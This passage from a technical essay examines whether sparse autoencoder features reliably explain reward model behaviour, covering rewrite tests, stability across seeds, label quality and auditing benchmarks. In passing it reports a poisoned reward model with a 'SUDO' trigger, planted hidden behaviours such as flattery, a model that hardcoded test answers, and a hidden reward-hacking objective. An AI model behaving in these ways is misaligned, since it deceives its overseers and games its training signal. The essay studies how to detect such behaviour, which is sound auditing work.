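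| A feature has a signed weight | "Feature 417, flattery, adds 0.8 points per unit of activation." | The feature has no match, or its match has a different weight or sign | Similar weights in nearly all the other runs |
| Ten features matter most | "These ten features have the largest effects on the score." | A feature splits, and its parts drop off the list | The same groups of features at the top across seeds and widths |
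| Nothing else matters | "No other property changes the score by more than 0.1 points." | It contains a reward-relevant feature that the original lacked | A tiny unexplained remainder, even on texts chosen to make it large |

### Testing the text instead of the features

An auditor can test whether a reward model favours compliments by scoring each response with and without one. This test uses only $r(x,y)$, so the result doesn't depend on what an SAE has learned. However, it is hard to change one property and nothing else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes such perfect edits as intractable and approximates them with a language model's rewrites.

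Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel some of the unintended changes by rewriting twice. A language model rewrites a response to remove a property, then rewrites the result to put it back. If $y'$ is the first rewrite and $y''$ the second, the estimated effect of the property is

$$r(x,y'') - r(x,y').$$

Whether a film review begins with a vowel shouldn't matter to a reward model. In one test, typos were added to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and it scored −5.6. Comparing it with the original would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero.

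The method assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the property's effect. The first assumption can easily fail if making an answer more precise also makes it shorter. For this reason, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tests reward models for superficial biases, tells the rewriter to keep a more precise answer about as long as the vague one.

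These corrections can change the conclusion. With them, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length for several leading reward models than they did by simply comparing long and short responses. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60, so an auditor can afford to test many properties this way.

Tests that use edited text cover only the properties someone thinks to check. Few auditors would have tried the word "SUDO" on the poisoned reward model described earlier. Averages can also hide opposite effects, as in the earlier example of apologies. And the tests don't show where in the network an effect arises, so they give an engineer nothing to monitor or suppress.

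Results on artificial texts may also not carry over to ordinary responses. A reader of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* pointed out that Riggs and Brinkmann's handwritten prompts might show only that the preference model scores unusual text badly.

### From one direction to a complete list

With a linear reward head, removing the component of the activation vector along the head's weight vector $w$ removes every effect on the score. At least one direction therefore always carries any given effect, so the claim that some direction does is weak. The claim becomes informative if removing the direction cancels the effect of compliments but not, for example, the effect of correct answers.

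An auditor can find a candidate direction without training an SAE, by adding compliments and averaging the change in activations. *One Bias After Another* (2026) similarly uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, to reduce several biases in reward models. A second dictionary with no single feature along the direction wouldn't contradict such a finding, since several of its features could represent the direction together.

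A signed weight does depend on the dictionary. A match at 0.7 doesn't guarantee the same sign, and rotating two features within their plane can change attributions of +1 and −1 into two zeros. Comparing several runs helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose an auditor picks a feature in one run and finds a match with the same sign in all nine others. If the sign agrees in a share $p$ of all possible runs, the probability of nine agreements is $p^9$. This is below 5% only when $p$ is below about 0.72, so the result rules out only those values at 95% confidence. Ruling out values below 0.95 would take 59 agreements.

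Researchers can also use labels to fix what a feature represents. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains an SAE-style network on the difference between a reward model's activations for two responses. Because sparsity alone doesn't determine which dimension represents which property, it trains selected dimensions to represent length, sycophancy, confidence and other chosen properties. This should make those dimensions easier to compare between runs, but it can't reveal a property that nobody has listed.

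A ranking is less likely to survive retraining than a single weight because every feature in it needs a match in the new dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the average feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. If ten features each had an independent 75% chance of a match, all ten would have one in only 5.6% of runs. The most important features probably recur more often than average, so this is a pessimistic estimate.

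A list of the top features can change even when the second dictionary captures everything the first one did. Suppose flattery contributes 2 points to a score, length 1.5 and citations 1.2. If a wider dictionary splits flattery into features worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 points, the top two change from flattery and length to length and citations. Zhang and colleagues state that their reward model's scores trace back to a small number of interpretable features. That tracing is exact for one trained model, but a model built on another dictionary could have a different list.

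The hardest claim to support is that a list of what a reward model values is complete, because every training run may miss the same features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) simulated activations from 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs the correct width and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. SAEs trained from different seeds could therefore agree on those common features and still miss most of the rest.

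Checking for a large unexplained remainder in the score helps, but random sampling can easily miss rare cases. A trigger that occurs in one response in 10,000 would be absent from a random sample of 3,000 responses 74% of the time. An auditor would also have to search for texts that make the remainder large, but a failed search wouldn't prove that none exist.

### Why a convincing label is weak evidence

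Audit reports usually describe features with labels written by a language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what can be inferred from good labels. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE, then used it to judge whether the marked parts of a text were where the feature was active.

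In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained networks, especially for larger models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. This suggests that the labels work because a random network still receives the same input vector each time "Paris" appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for "Paris" and a label can describe it accurately.

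However, features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while later-layer features in the trained networks responded to a wider variety. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average label scores can't show that SAEs find more in a trained network. Stability was more informative in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, where it fell sharply on an untrained GPT-2.

Labels can also look good when the SAE has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models but fixed the SAEs' directions or encoder weights at random values, or kept the directions close to random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing a model's factual knowledge, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

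The label "URLs" may correctly describe when a reward model's feature is active, but it isn't evidence that preference training produced the feature or that another SAE would find it.

### Do useful features have to be repeatable?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are valuable for discovering concepts nobody had thought of. They accept that simpler methods often do better when the concept is already known, and cite a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using SAE codes did no better than those using the original activations. But an SAE can suggest a concept that someone would otherwise have to name before building a classifier for it.

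In their view, an unreliable feature does limited harm because researchers can check the idea without it. Suppose a feature suggests that a reward model dislikes mentions of sustainability. Researchers can label responses for that property directly and compare the scores, and from then on they don't need the feature's activations. (An edited-text test would still be necessary to show that sustainability causes the difference.)

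Testing a feature's description with prompts can be useful even when the test fails. In Riggs and Brinkmann's work, some features seemed to respond to film titles and famous people, but prompts based on those descriptions didn't have the expected effect on the reward. Riggs later suspected that the features were part of a group for items in a list.

Other researchers set a stricter standard for features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses such as oversight. Song and colleagues warn that when features are severely unstable, the results of removing or steering them can be "seed-dependent artifacts".

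The two positions differ most over how an auditor uses a feature after finding it. If the auditor uses features only to suggest experiments, they should keep features from every run, including those with no match in other runs. A feature that appears in 10% of runs has a 65% chance of appearing in at least one of ten runs. If the auditor reports the feature's weight as a fact about the reward model, the 10% rate is a reason to leave it out. Repeatability still matters a little for discovery, because later checks can reject a false idea but can't recover one that every run missed.

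Repeatability matters most when someone uses features to describe a reward model or to compare two of them. It matters less for a tool that relies on one fixed SAE. *SteerRM* creates pairs of responses that differ in format, finds the features that respond to the difference and suppresses them. If that reduces formatting bias on new texts, the tool works, even if another SAE would have needed different features. Song and colleagues also allow that a one-off study may do better to use its compute for longer training than for a consistency check, as long as it reports the missing check as a limitation.

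It is less clear that SAEs are the best source of ideas. Another reader of Riggs and Brinkmann's post asked whether they could have found the same biases by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. Riggs replied that features also show when an edit changes something else that affects the reward, such as punctuation. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from written explanations of a reward model's scores and filters them with counterfactual tests. From 50 response pairs, it produced six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

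### Audits with a known answer

A direct way to test discovery is to plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each model, with or without one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

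The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs without an extra tool and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another language model write many varied text openings for the target to continue. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case. On a model trained to oppose AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without them and 8 of 16 with them, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend this kind of use. Three other tools, however, raised the count to 14 or 15. On a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions. The weak result may therefore be partly due to the agent rather than the features.

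Sheshadri and colleagues also describe an earlier auditing game from 2025 in which three of four human teams detected a language model's hidden reward-hacking objective. That count doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents also uncovered a hidden goal.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript, which is another reason for caution about such tools.

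A planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 small language models, each with a hidden decision rule, using a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens, which translates middle-layer activations into likely next words, tended to improve most at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most. A tool can therefore fail partly because planting the behaviour damaged the model.

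None of these audits examined a reward model or compared dictionaries trained from different seeds. AuditBench used existing public SAEs, so its results are evidence about whether SAEs help an auditor find something, not about whether a second SAE would find the same thing. The earlier test on a poisoned reward model is more relevant, but it didn't compare seeds either.

### A procedure for checking a claim

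An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours compliments could check the claim as follows:

1. **Edit the text.** Rewrite responses twice, as in RATE, and measure the effect of adding and removing compliments separately. Keep some prompts aside for the later steps.
2. **Train several SAEs.** Use about ten seeds at one width and a few at a narrower and a wider one, with the training data in a different order each time. Try more than one value of $k$, since too small a value can cause splitting.
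3. **Attribute the effect to a group.** In each run, select the features whose activations change most when a compliment is added, then measure their combined effect on the prompts kept aside. For an SAE that reads the same vector as a linear head, this is

$$T = \sum_{j \in G} (z_j' - z_j)\,(w \cdot a_j),$$

where $G$ is the group and $z_j$ and $z_j'$ are the activations before and after the edit. At a middle layer, remove the whole group and rescore both texts. To compare subspaces instead, remove the part of each activation vector that lies in the span of the group's directions.

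4. **Report every run.** Give the size of each group, its total and its largest single contribution, and include any runs that found no such features.
5. **Add random controls.** Train an SAE with the same settings on a copy of the reward model with random weights, and compare its label scores and match rates. On the real model, repeat the attribution with random groups of features of the same size and similar frequency, and with an SAE whose directions are fixed at random.

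A large enough group makes agreement almost automatic. If $G$ contains every feature, $T$ is the whole effect that the SAE reconstructs, so any two accurate SAEs will agree on it. Agreement between small groups is more informative, but it is weak evidence of what the trained SAEs have learned if an SAE with random directions gives an equally small group with the same total.

Suppose the edits raise the score by 2.1 points on average, and five runs give these invented results:

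| Run | Features in the group | Largest single contribution | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

An auditor who saw only run 5, where the second feature contributes −0.8, might report that one kind of compliment lowers the score. An auditor who saw only run 1 might report a single flattery feature that adds 1.9 points. Neither claim holds across the runs. If the controls look different, the auditor can report that compliments raise the score by about 2.1 points on these prompts, and that a group of one to four features accounts for 1.8 to 2.0 of those points in every run. The other 0.1 to 0.3 points come from features outside the group or from the SAE's reconstruction error.
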